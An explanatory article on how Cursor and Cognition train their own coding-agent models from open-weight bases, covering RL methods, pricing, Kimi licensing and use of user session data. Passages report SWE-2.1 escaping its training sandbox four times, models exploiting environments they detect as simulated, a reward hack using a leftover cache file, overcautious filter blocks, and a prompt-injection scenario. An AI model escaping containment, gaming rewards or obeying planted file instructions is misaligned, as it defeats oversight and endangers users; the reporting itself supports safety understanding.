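# Coding-tool and agent companies that train their own models on user sessions

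## Companies that moved from selling others' models to training their own

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in language model. The San Francisco company Anysphere launched it in 2023, and professional programmers adopted it quickly, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025). At first, Cursor mostly sold access to models trained by OpenAI and Anthropic. Windsurf, a rival editor, also relied on other companies' models, especially Anthropic's Claude. Both editors have since added models trained by their own makers. On some coding tests, these models come close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, and they cost less.

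Firms like these are application-layer companies because their main business is a product built on language models rather than developing general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose models.

A request typed into an AI code editor involves up to four parties. The user writes the request, and the application company runs the editor and decides what to send to which model. The model supplier trained the model, and a host runs it on its chips and charges by the token, a piece of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. The supplier and host are often the same firm, but not always. Cognition, which now owns Windsurf, trained the model SWE-1.6 itself but used two other companies to host it. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks served a free version at 200 tokens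 per second and Cerebras served a paid version at 950.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a model to fix an invoice export that shows every date one day early. The model can only produce text, so to open a file it writes a request to use a tool. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. A model that pursues a task over many such steps is an agent. Cursor gives the model tools for reading and editing files, running terminal commands and searching a whole codebase by meaning, according to *Composer*, the launch post for the company's first agent model.

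After a dozen steps, the agent has edited the function that converts time zones and a settings file unrelated to the fault. The developer keeps the first edit and discards the second. The session trace contains the complaint, the surrounding code, the model's text and tool calls, and whether the developer kept each edit.

A company that wants its own agent model usually starts with a base model, one that somebody has already trained, and trains it further. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning (RL). The company gives the model many tasks like the invoice bug, has it attempt each one repeatedly in an isolated copy of a working computer, and scores the attempts. An attempt that corrects the date and passes the tests might score 1, and one that breaks the export might score 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the higher-scoring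 attempts more likely. To train Composer, Cursor needed to run hundreds of thousands of these environments at once.

Tests alone are a poor way to score code, because bloated code can pass them. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues) therefore describes combining tests with written criteria for code quality and a second agent that tries out the finished product in a browser.

A developer's judgment of the code is another kind of score, and it doesn't require anyone to write a test. Windsurf used a similar measure to compare its first agent model with Claude. Cognition's *SWE-1*, a launch post from before Cognition owned Windsurf, describes a blind experiment in which users did not know which model they had, and the company counted the lines each model wrote that users accepted and kept. Windsurf used this count to evaluate a finished model. Using it as a reward in training is a further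 step, and companies differ in whether they say they do this.

A single product name can cover several checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's parameters. Cognition released a preview of SWE-1.6 in March 2026. Users found that it overthought simple problems and sometimes got stuck repeating the same reasoning. For the April release, Choudhury and colleagues redid their own stage of training from the start, with a penalty on long attempts. The two checkpoints scored about the same on SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of software engineering tasks, but behaved quite differently in use.

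### Models and owners

Cursor's first model of its own, Cursor Tab, completes code as the developer types rather than working as an agent. Cursor says it learned from Tab that developers want the smartest model that is still fast enough to work alongside. The company then tested a prototype agent called Cheetah, which led to Composer.

The companies have added more and more of their own training to the base models. Teo and colleagues described SWE-1.5 as trained "at a relatively small scale". Cursor substantially increased RL for Composer 1.5, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described Composer 2 as an attempt to keep up with larger firms. handyai noted in *Model Drop* (2026) that Composer 2.5 uses the same base checkpoint as Composer 2, which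 is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. But Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

The growth is easier to follow at Cognition, because the company publishes the base model's scores beside its own. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, started from a model that its makers had already trained extensively with RL, and still raised its score from 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, a benchmark Cognition designed. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports RL on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes a new stage before RL, in which the company trained the base model on a few trillion tokens of articles, code and other text. Cognition trained its newest release, described in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), on tasks that last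 from a few minutes to many hours.

| Date | Model | Released by | What the company offered | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Composer | Cursor Tab | Cursor | Code completion while typing | Cursor |
| May 2025 | SWE-1 | Windsurf | Tool use near Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level, cheaper to serve | Cognition |
| 29 October 2025 | Composer | Cursor | Four times the speed of similar models | Bloomberg; Cursor |
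| 29 October 2025 | SWE-1.5 | Cognition | Up to 950 tokens a second | Teo and colleagues |
| 9 February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Cursor | A balance of intelligence and speed | TestingCatalog |
| 19 March 2026 | Composer 2 | Cursor | Lengthy coding tasks at lower cost | Bloomberg |
| 7 April 2026 | SWE-1.6 | Cognition | Fewer needless steps; free for three months | Choudhury and colleagues |
| 18 May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Cursor | Same standard price as Composer 2 | handyai |
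| 8 July 2026 | SWE-1.7 | Cognition | Long tasks, at 1,000 tokens a second | Pan and colleagues |
| 10 September 2026 | SWE-2 | Cognition | Several effort levels in one model | Cognition |
| 4 November 2026 | SWE-2 Flash | Cognition | One-fifth of SWE-2's price, three times its speed | Cognition |
| 24 November 2026 | SWE-2.1 | Cognition | Large gains in coding and cybersecurity | Cognition |

Cognition, until then known for the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf in July 2025 after OpenAI dropped its own attempt to buy it, according to Exame's *Startup de IA que escreve código dobra receita em 4 meses* (2026). Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November but kept Cursor's harness and still let users choose other companies' models, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*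 (2026).

Composer 2.5 appears to still be the latest Composer model in early December 2026. Users have been asking for a successor in a Cursor forum thread called *Please release Composer 3 soon*. An undated staff reply there promises new models "of this size" but gives no names or release dates.

### Competition, speed and price

Anthropic and OpenAI supply models to Cursor but also compete with it through their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which they offer on flat monthly plans. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Cursor's estimate that a customer on a $200 Claude Code plan could use about $5,000 of computing in a month. An editor that buys the same model at list price cannot match that. Cursor's consumer subscriptions reportedly lost money, and the company relied on contracts with businesses. Cursor has an interest in the $5,000 figure,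 which describes a very heavy user, but it depends on its competitors' models whatever the exact number. A supplier can also cut off access, as OpenAI planned to do to Cursor in November 2026 before it granted a temporary extension.

Cognition uses the same worry as a selling point. It calls itself an independent agent lab and combines its own models with other companies' models so that customers are not tied to one supplier.

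Cursor said it built Composer for speed. Its claim of a fourfold speed advantage comes from an internal benchmark, and it acknowledged in a footnote to the launch post that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both outperformed Composer on quality. Cursor was offering a somewhat weaker model that answers before the developer's attention wanders. Cognition made a similar tradeoff with SWE-1.5. One of its engineers said the new model made a routine change to a configuration file in under five seconds, compared with about 20 for existing agents.

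Some of SWE-1.5's speed comes from the host's hardware and some from the harness. Teo and colleagues rewrote the parts of Windsurf that check code and run commands, which saved up to two seconds a step. But a company that has a model's parameters can choose the host, and it can train the model inside the harness customers will use. SWE-1.5 did worse in other harnesses, partly because more of its tool calls failed.

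In The Decoder's March 2026 comparison, Cursor's Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. These prices are now out of date, but they show that Cursor was aiming to charge much less.

The invoice bug gives a sense of scale. At every step the harness sends the conversation so far back to the model, so input piles up much faster than output. Say the session takes 20 steps, with an average of 20,000 tokens going in and 1,000 coming out. That makes 400,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. Leaving aside the discounts that suppliers give for repeated input, the session would have cost:

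| Model, at March 2026 prices | Input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $0.60 | $0.15 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, short context | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

The standard version cost a tenth as much as Opus. But Cursor defaulted to the Fast version, which the company described as equally intelligent, and Opus cost only a little over three times as much as that. The gap narrowed again for default users in May, when Composer 2.5 kept the standard price but its Fast version went up to $3 and $15. The same session would then have cost $1.50, more than GPT-5.4 had cost in March.

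List prices can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites measurements by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, on a common set of coding tasks. Composer 2.5 in fast mode cost an average of $0.44 per task and scored 63 on the firm's coding index. Claude Code with Opus 4.7, at its highest reasoning setting, cost $4.14 per task and scored 67. These figures are better evidence of a saving than list prices, but they compare Composer with the most expensive way of running its rival.

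These figures exclude the cost of training models. Cognition rents a cluster of Nvidia servers for hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its cash burn could reach $800 million in 2026, according to press reports that Exame collected. Investors told TechCrunch that Cursor sold itself to SpaceX largely because it lacked enough computing capacity. According to Cadena 3's *Cognition alcanza una valoración de $48 mil millones*, Cognition's own models should bring it closer to breaking even by reducing what it spends on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which is plausible but still a forecast. A company that trains its own model takes on a fixed cost in place of one that rises with use, so it saves money only if enough customers choose its model.

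### Why oversight comes into it

Frontier developers wrote the best-known safety frameworks for their own models. In these documents, a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. An application company that only resold a frontier developer's models could leave most of this work to its supplier. Once the company trains a base model further, its customers use a different model from the one the original developer tested.

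Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 had trained exclusively on code and would not help anyone with their taxes. But breaking into computers also largely involves code, so a specialized coding model could still be good at it. Cognition reports that SWE-2 scored 36.1% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software vulnerabilities, and that less than eleven weeks later SWE-2.1 scored 80%. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 91% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 100% on the same test.

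The risk also appeared before release. Cognition had attacked its own training setup to find weak points and built a test in which the model tries to escape its isolated environment. During training, SWE-2.1 found new ways out four times. Each time the system alerted the researchers, who by Cognition's account responded immediately. The company also chose which uses of the finished model to block, and it is giving a version with looser limits to its own security product, Devin Security. Cognition began by building products on other firms' models, but it was now making the kinds of decisions that frontier developers' frameworks exist to govern.

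## The open-weight models that company-trained agents start from

Cursor's Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which means anyone can download its parameters and train them further under the terms of its licence. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that learning to train a model from scratch would have taken Cursor a very long time, and that starting from a finished one let it ship something useful quickly. He hoped later versions would use Cursor's own base model. In May 2026, Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

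### Choosing Kimi

The fullest public account of how an application-layer company turns a base model into an agent is the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor compared several open models on three tests of its own:

- FreshBench asks factual questions about programming. Cursor wrote them from moments when earlier Composer models had to search the web or read a library's source code.
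- The state-tracking test gives the model a file and a long series of edits, then measures how many characters of the final file it gets wrong.
- The last test measures how well the model predicts Cursor's private code, which it can't have memorised. For each token, the test takes the probability the model gave to the token that really came next and adds up the negative logarithms. A lower total means better prediction.

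| Base model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Prediction total, millions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 |

Kimi did best on only the first test, and DeepSeek did best on the other two. Cursor says it chose Kimi because it performed strongly in general and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored tests of agent skill at this stage because RL changes that skill so much that a base model's score predicts little.

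Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small routing layer picks a few of many sub-networks to process each token. Running it therefore takes much less computation than running a model of the same size that uses every parameter.

All three candidates came from Chinese companies. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* argues that Western companies offered little to compete with them in March 2026. Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed, Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used only 5.1 billion parameters per token. VentureBeat also claims that heavy further training works poorly on OpenAI's open models, but its only support is their reputation among developers.

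### Continued pretraining on code

Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, in this case mostly code. It used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000 so the model could handle long sessions. In a short final phase, it trained the model on examples of targeted coding tasks. Cassano said this stage teaches the model about libraries and common patterns in code, and that the data also included web text.

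To check that this stage was worthwhile, Cursor ran an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining and then trained each with identical RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after RL. Three copies of one small model are weak evidence about a trillion-parameter model, but the result supports Cursor's decision to add the stage, which Composer 1's training did not include.

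### Reinforcement learning inside a copy of the product

In RL, Cursor compares each attempt's score with the average for the group of attempts at the same task:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i and G is the number of attempts. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A common version of this method also divides A_i by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor left that step out because it can make small differences in reward count as much as large ones. In the invoice example, suppose two of four attempts fix the dates and score 1 while the other two fail and score 0. The scores are 0.5 above or below the average, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives +1 or −1. If all four attempts fix the bug but two score 1.00 and two score 0.98 because of untidy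 code, such as a stray comment, the differences from the average and the standard deviation are both 0.01, so the division again gives +1 or −1.

Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The quantity x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Cursor doesn't give the values of k and q. If k were 1 and q were 0.5, the first three units of effort would take off 2 points, but three more units after the 99th would take off only 0.3. The curve therefore strongly encourages the model to finish an easy job quickly but does little to make it abandon a hard one.

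Long tasks can also involve more text than a model can take in at once. Composer learns to summarise its work when it nears the limit and to continue from that summary. The final reward applies to all of this work, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that keep the details needed later. According to VentureBeat, Cursor reported that, compared with carefully written summary prompts, this method halved the errors caused by compressing earlier work and used a fifth of the tokens.

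All of this happens in simulated sessions that resemble the real editor as closely as possible. The model uses Cursor's harness with a separate copy of the product's backend. Cursor deliberately departs from the real editor in some ways, such as by checking tool calls more strictly, and uses a proxy to limit what the agent can reach on the internet. Cassano said Cursor didn't buy environments from outside vendors, because public GitHub repositories can supply so many.

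He said realism also matters because the model can sometimes tell that an environment is simulated, and it then uses tricks that earn more reward there. He gave no figures, but the observation is also relevant to safety, because safety tests usually run in simulated environments.

The gains over Kimi depend on the test and on who ran it:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
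|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's largest gain over Kimi is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi does in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than Kimi's self-reported score. Much of the improvement seems to be in doing the work Cursor's users do with the tools they have, which was Cursor's stated aim.

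### What Cursor leaves out about the data

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes number formats and network traffic in detail but gives very little information about data. Cursor describes the text for continued pretraining only as "a large code-dominated data mix". The report omits the number of tokens, the sources of the code and the total compute, and doesn't state whether the mix included customers' code or sessions.

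In the podcast, the interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested to Cassano that Cursor could train at nearly the scale of pretraining because so much interesting code passes through its product, and he replied, "Yeah." That implies that the training data included user data, but a one-word answer to a leading question doesn't establish which data Cursor used or under what settings. Cassano declined to answer when Huang asked about the reward signal in the simulated training.

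Cursor made FreshBench's questions from records of Composer at work but doesn't say whose sessions they were. It does say that the sessions used for CursorBench came from its own engineering team.

### How Kimi's name came out

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning Kimi. Its launch post, *Composer 2*, credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" but didn't name the base model.

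Within hours, a developer posting as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on his own machine and saw that it was requesting a model named `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. The name strongly suggests Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat's account is more specific about who found the name and how.

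Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the same day that Composer 2 started from an open-source base. Co-founder Aman Sanger called not naming the base "a miss" and promised to name it next time, The Indian Express (2026) reported.

According to the blog WhyOps, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence. Two colleagues raised the same issue and later deleted their posts. Moonshot's official Kimi account then congratulated Cursor in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. Moonshot said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

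Cursor has since been more open about which models it starts from. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush named Kimi K2.5 and thanked the team behind it. Cursor named the model again when it launched Composer 2.5.

Neither company has explained the original silence. VentureBeat points to Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion, which depended partly on its standing as a research company, and to customers' unease about Chinese technology. The Decoder suggests that naming Kimi would have meant admitting that Cursor couldn't build a frontier model itself. These explanations are plausible guesses.

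### Whether the attribution clause applied

Moonshot AI released Kimi under the MIT License, a permissive open-source licence, with one added condition. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2 requires commercial products that use the model or "any derivative works thereof" to prominently display "Kimi K2" in their interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A Hacker News commenter quoted the licence for the later K2.5, which has the same thresholds but requires the name "Kimi K2.5".

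Composer 2 is Kimi K2.5 with altered parameters, so it very likely counts as a "derivative work". Cursor had far fewer than 100 million users, but passing either threshold is enough. The Indian Express reported annualised revenue above $2 billion, or roughly $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue limit. Cursor could argue that the relevant product is Composer and not the whole editor, but Composer would still exceed the limit if it brought in 12% of that revenue. WhyOps found no mention of Kimi in Cursor's interface.

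The public licence alone probably required Cursor to provide a label, which it didn't do. But Moonshot can offer a customer the same model on different terms, and its statement suggests that it had done so through Fireworks. The companies haven't published that agreement, which may have waived the label. Moonshot may also have chosen not to insist on it. Cursor failed to tell its users where the model came from, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it broke the licence.

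Moonshot has since written stricter terms for the larger Kimi K3. Under a clause quoted by Willison (2026), a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The clause is clearly aimed at hosts such as Fireworks. It may also cover a company that sells access to its own K3-based model inside an editor, depending on how the licence defines "Model as a Service".

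### The claim that Kimi supplied a quarter of the compute

Robinson defended Composer 2 as mostly Cursor's work, saying that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's own training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat report the claim in the same terms. The Decoder reports a different claim, that Kimi supplied a quarter of the *pretraining*.

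If Moonshot used one unit of compute to train Kimi, then by Robinson's account Cursor used three more, split in an unknown proportion between continued pretraining and RL. If two of those three went to RL, Kimi would account for half of the pretraining compute. By The Decoder's account, Cursor spent all three units on continued pretraining and additional compute on RL. The Indian Express quotes Robinson directly, and his words support the first account.

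No outsider can check the figure. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, so each trillion tokens of continued pretraining would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule can't give a total without the number of tokens, and some AI laws depend on that total. RL compute is harder to estimate because the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from. Cassano said that in theory generating them takes about a third as many chips as the training, and Robinson didn't say whether he had counted that work.

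His figure also measures effort, not where the model's abilities came from. Kimi could write code and use tools before Cursor trained it, and Cursor chose it because building those abilities from scratch would have taken too long.

### Cognition's unnamed base

Cognition disclosed less about its early models. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) said that the company trained SWE-1.6 from the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, but they didn't name that model. They reported that both ran at 950 tokens per second, and that improvements to the training system had made a hundred times more compute available since SWE-1.5. The preview scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro.

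The matching speed is consistent with a shared base model but doesn't identify it, since many models could reach 950 tokens per second on suitable hardware. Anyone outside Cognition who names the base model is therefore inferring it, unless they have evidence like the identifier Fynn found.

### What a base passes on

A company that trains an agent from an open-weight model starts with that model's existing behaviour. The model may refuse to write malware, give slanted answers to political questions, or obey hostile instructions hidden in a file. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists public weights for the finished model but none for the version before Moonshot trained it to act as an assistant and agent. Companies that start from the public release therefore also get whatever behaviour that training produced.

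Some safeguards don't come with a model's weights. When Cursor ran rival models on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex. These were ordinary benchmark tasks, so blocking them was overcautious, but it shows that OpenAI was checking customers' requests. A company that downloads open weights has no such filters unless it or its host adds them.

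Cursor's training could also make the model less likely to refuse requests that Kimi refused. It changes all of the model's parameters and rewards finished work. If the agent should complete every training task, the model is never trained to refuse. Developers can prevent this by including requests that the model should refuse and rewarding refusals. Cursor describes rewards for coding style, communication and good use of tools, but none for refusals.

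RL has changed these models in ways that their developers didn't intend. Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal, so Cursor added rewards to correct this. The SWE-1.6 preview learned to search with complicated terminal commands that users had to approve every 10 to 20 seconds. In one training task for Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted a function to test whether the model could rewrite it, but the model reward-hacked the task by recovering part of the answer from a leftover cache file. These cases make it unsafe to assume that RL left Kimi's other behaviour unchanged, although none of them involves a refusal.

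The base model's political slant may be more likely to survive training, because coding tasks rarely involve politics. It could still affect a coding tool's output, for example when a developer asks for a list of countries to fill a menu or a filter that blocks extremist posts.

Hidden instructions are a more immediate danger for an agent. A downloaded file in the invoice project might contain an instruction for AI tools to send the company's passwords to an outside address. The agent has to read files to do its job, and if its base model obeys commands wherever they appear, the agent may inherit that weakness. Besides CursorBench, Cursor lists targeted tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, avoids needless edits, writes clean code and responds to interruptions. None of these covers hostile text or harmful requests.

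A direct check wouldn't be hard to design. Cursor could give Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 the same harmful requests, political questions and booby-trapped files in the same harness, then count how often each model went wrong. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. On its page for Kimi K2.5, NVIDIA gives the general advice that fine-tuned models need additional testing with data from their intended use.

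The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K2.5, in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. In its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2, and found its performance on safeguards and security mixed. CAISI doesn't appear to have published a test of K2.5 itself.

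The most troubling result is that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, and the model helped with both. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested K3 together. They found it well behind the leading American models at attacking software but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3 is newer than K2.5, the model Composer is built on, so the result may not apply to K2.5. But if K2.5 complied as readily, it had few cyber refusals for Cursor's training to weaken, and Cursor would have needed to add its own.

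### What open weights make possible

Open bases also have safety advantages. Outsiders can examine the same parameters that a company starts from, without needing the developer's permission or relying on a service that may change. If they find a flaw in K2.5, they know to look for it in both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. But the European Open Source AI Index found no training code for K2.5, so outsiders can't repeat its training. VentureBeat notes that NVIDIA publishes the datasets and RL recipes for two of its Nemotron models along with their weights, which allows a much closer inspection.

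Open weights also let smaller companies compete. The Decoder argues that Cursor should have boasted about using Kimi, because if a small team can come close to OpenAI and Anthropic by training an open model, that casts doubt on the value of those companies' expensive base models. Composer 2's scores give this argument some support.

But these benefits apply mainly to the base model. Cursor keeps Composer's parameters private, so outsiders can't inspect them as they can Kimi's. When Composer 1 came out, Willison (2025) couldn't find a way to call it directly through an API and had to test it in the editor's chat panel.

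## What a coding session records and how companies use it in training

Programmers do their work inside a code editor, so it can record much more of that work than a chat window can. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store users' code, prompts and "editor actions" and train its models on them, unless users turn on Privacy Mode. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found the same wording in place on 9 September 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor.

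That wording gives Cursor permission but doesn't show whether Cursor has used it. It is harder to establish what the companies have done with sessions.

### The invoice bug as a data record

Suppose the developer who fixed the invoice dates also complained about the stray settings edit, and rewrote part of the fix the next day. An editor could log all of this:

| What the product can log | In the invoice session |
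|---|---|
| Prompt | "The invoice export shows every date one day early" |
| Open files and other context | The export code and the files the developer had opened recently |
| Model's text and tool calls | A search for the date function, several file reads, two edits |
| Terminal output | One failing test, then a clean run |
| Diffs (the exact lines changed) | Six lines in the time-zone function, one in the settings file |
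| Acceptance | The developer keeps the first edit and discards the second |
| Follow-up message | "Why did you touch the settings?" |
| Later changes to the edit | A day later, four of the six lines are still there |

Much of this already passes through the company's servers. Composer 2's prompt includes recent file information and the user's earlier messages, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, so Cursor only has to keep what it sends to the model. The data in the bottom row takes more work to collect, because the editor has to check the code again after the session ends. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes a similar feature, Cursor Blame, which traces code in a project's saved history back to the agent request that produced it.

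Reactions can be misleading. The log looks the same whether the developer rewrote those two lines because they were wrong or because a colleague wanted a different date format.

### What a company has to keep for each use

A company can use this record as a source of realistic tasks, a demonstration for the model to imitate, a reward signal, or evidence for product decisions.

To make a task out of the invoice session, the company restores the project to its state before the fix, gives a model the complaint and checks the new answer. It needs the prompt, a copy of the code from before the fix and a way to check the result, such as a test or the fix the developer kept, but it can discard the original agent's steps. Cursor turned its engineers' sessions into CursorBench in roughly this way. The median CursorBench request is only 390 characters long, but the solution changes 181 lines. In the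 public benchmarks Cursor compared, descriptions ran from 1,185 to 3,055 characters for changes of 7 to 10 lines. Real developers request larger changes with less explanation, which is why a company would want their sessions as tasks. It would also want many of them, since Cursor never trains on the same RL prompt twice.

Companies can also get training tasks from public code, without a record of anyone's session. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-finding model that Cognition trained with another company, Applied Compute. One of its training examples comes from the public project goose, where a change made the program hang while waiting for a lock it already held. Developers later fixed the bug, and their fix gives the training system a correct answer to compare with the model's.

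Using sessions as demonstrations requires a much more complete record. The model learns to predict a good session token by token, so the company must keep every message, tool call and result in order. It also needs to know which parts were good, or the model will learn mistakes such as editing the settings file. It also matters who wrote those parts. If Claude fixed the dates, training Composer to imitate the fix would be distillation, which model suppliers restrict by contract. Cursor and Cognition don't describe imitating customers' sessions in their accounts of training Composer and the SWE models, but Cursor doesn't identify the source of the examples it used in the short phase before Composer 2's RL.

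To train a model with rewards from user sessions, a company needs the exact input, the model's output, the user's reaction and the checkpoint that produced the output. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reconstruction of this kind of training, in which the training system receives requests, responses and a record of whether the user accepted each response. The checkpoint matters because the standard method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own behaviour, so older data becomes less useful after each update. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trained it on which suggestions users accepted. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor now rewards Composer in a similar way.

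Companies can often make product decisions from totals alone. For some users, Cursor removed the agent's ability to search a codebase by meaning, and it found that questions about large codebases were among the cases where the loss hurt most. Counting outcomes for each group would be enough to learn this.

Companies can also keep a full session for product research and rule out training on it. If a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript in a feedback survey, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months and promises not to train models on it. The editor Zed keeps no prompts or code by default, according to Zed's *AI Privacy*. It stores a conversation only if the user rates a response.

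Evidence about the product can still end up in a reward. Before training the final SWE-Check model, Feng and colleagues measured how long users of an early internal version waited before switching away. They penalised slow answers according to the share of those users who would already have left. If 20% had left after 10 seconds and 70% after a minute, a 10-second answer would lose roughly 0.2 and a one-minute answer 0.7. For this, the company needed only one duration per session and none of the code. They added the penalty only after the model had become good at finding bugs. When they applied it from the start, the model tended to learn to give fast, shallow answers.

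### Windsurf's shared timeline

Windsurf built SWE-1 around what it called the shared timeline, a running record of what the developer and the model each do. According to the launch post, which Cognition now hosts, a developer using Windsurf's agent, Cascade, can change code by hand and type "continue", and Cascade takes the change into account. Windsurf later added terminal output and errors from a browser preview to the timeline. Its autocomplete also uses the developer's searches and copied text.

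The model reads all of this while it works, but Windsurf never plainly said whether it also trained on stored timelines. It said that insight from its "heavily-used" editor enabled it to build the timeline and a training method that covered unfinished work and long tasks. It also said it could tell what to improve by looking at which steps the models completed without the user stepping in. Engineers could do that without training on the logs, by studying them and writing their own training tasks.

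Windsurf came closest to saying it trained on real user sessions when it described SWE-1 as "built and overfit" to its users' interactions with Cascade. Training on either real Cascade sessions or good imitations of them would produce that kind of fit.

A version of Windsurf's terms recorded by ConductAtlas allows the company to use autocomplete content to improve models that rank or score code, but "never" to improve generative models. On its face, this excludes training SWE-1-mini, the small model behind Windsurf's autocomplete, on what people typed there. The clause doesn't mention Cascade sessions. Windsurf also said on a security page that team and enterprise plans had zero data retention by default and that many individual users had turned it on. If those policies were in force when Windsurf trained SWE-1, the company had far fewer stored sessions to train on than its number of users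 would suggest.

Windsurf used coding sessions to test its models. One of its benchmarks starts in the middle of an existing Cascade session, with the task half finished, and scores the model's response to the developer's next message from 0 to 10. The score combines judgments of helpfulness, efficiency and correctness with the accuracy of the edits. Windsurf didn't say whose sessions it used.

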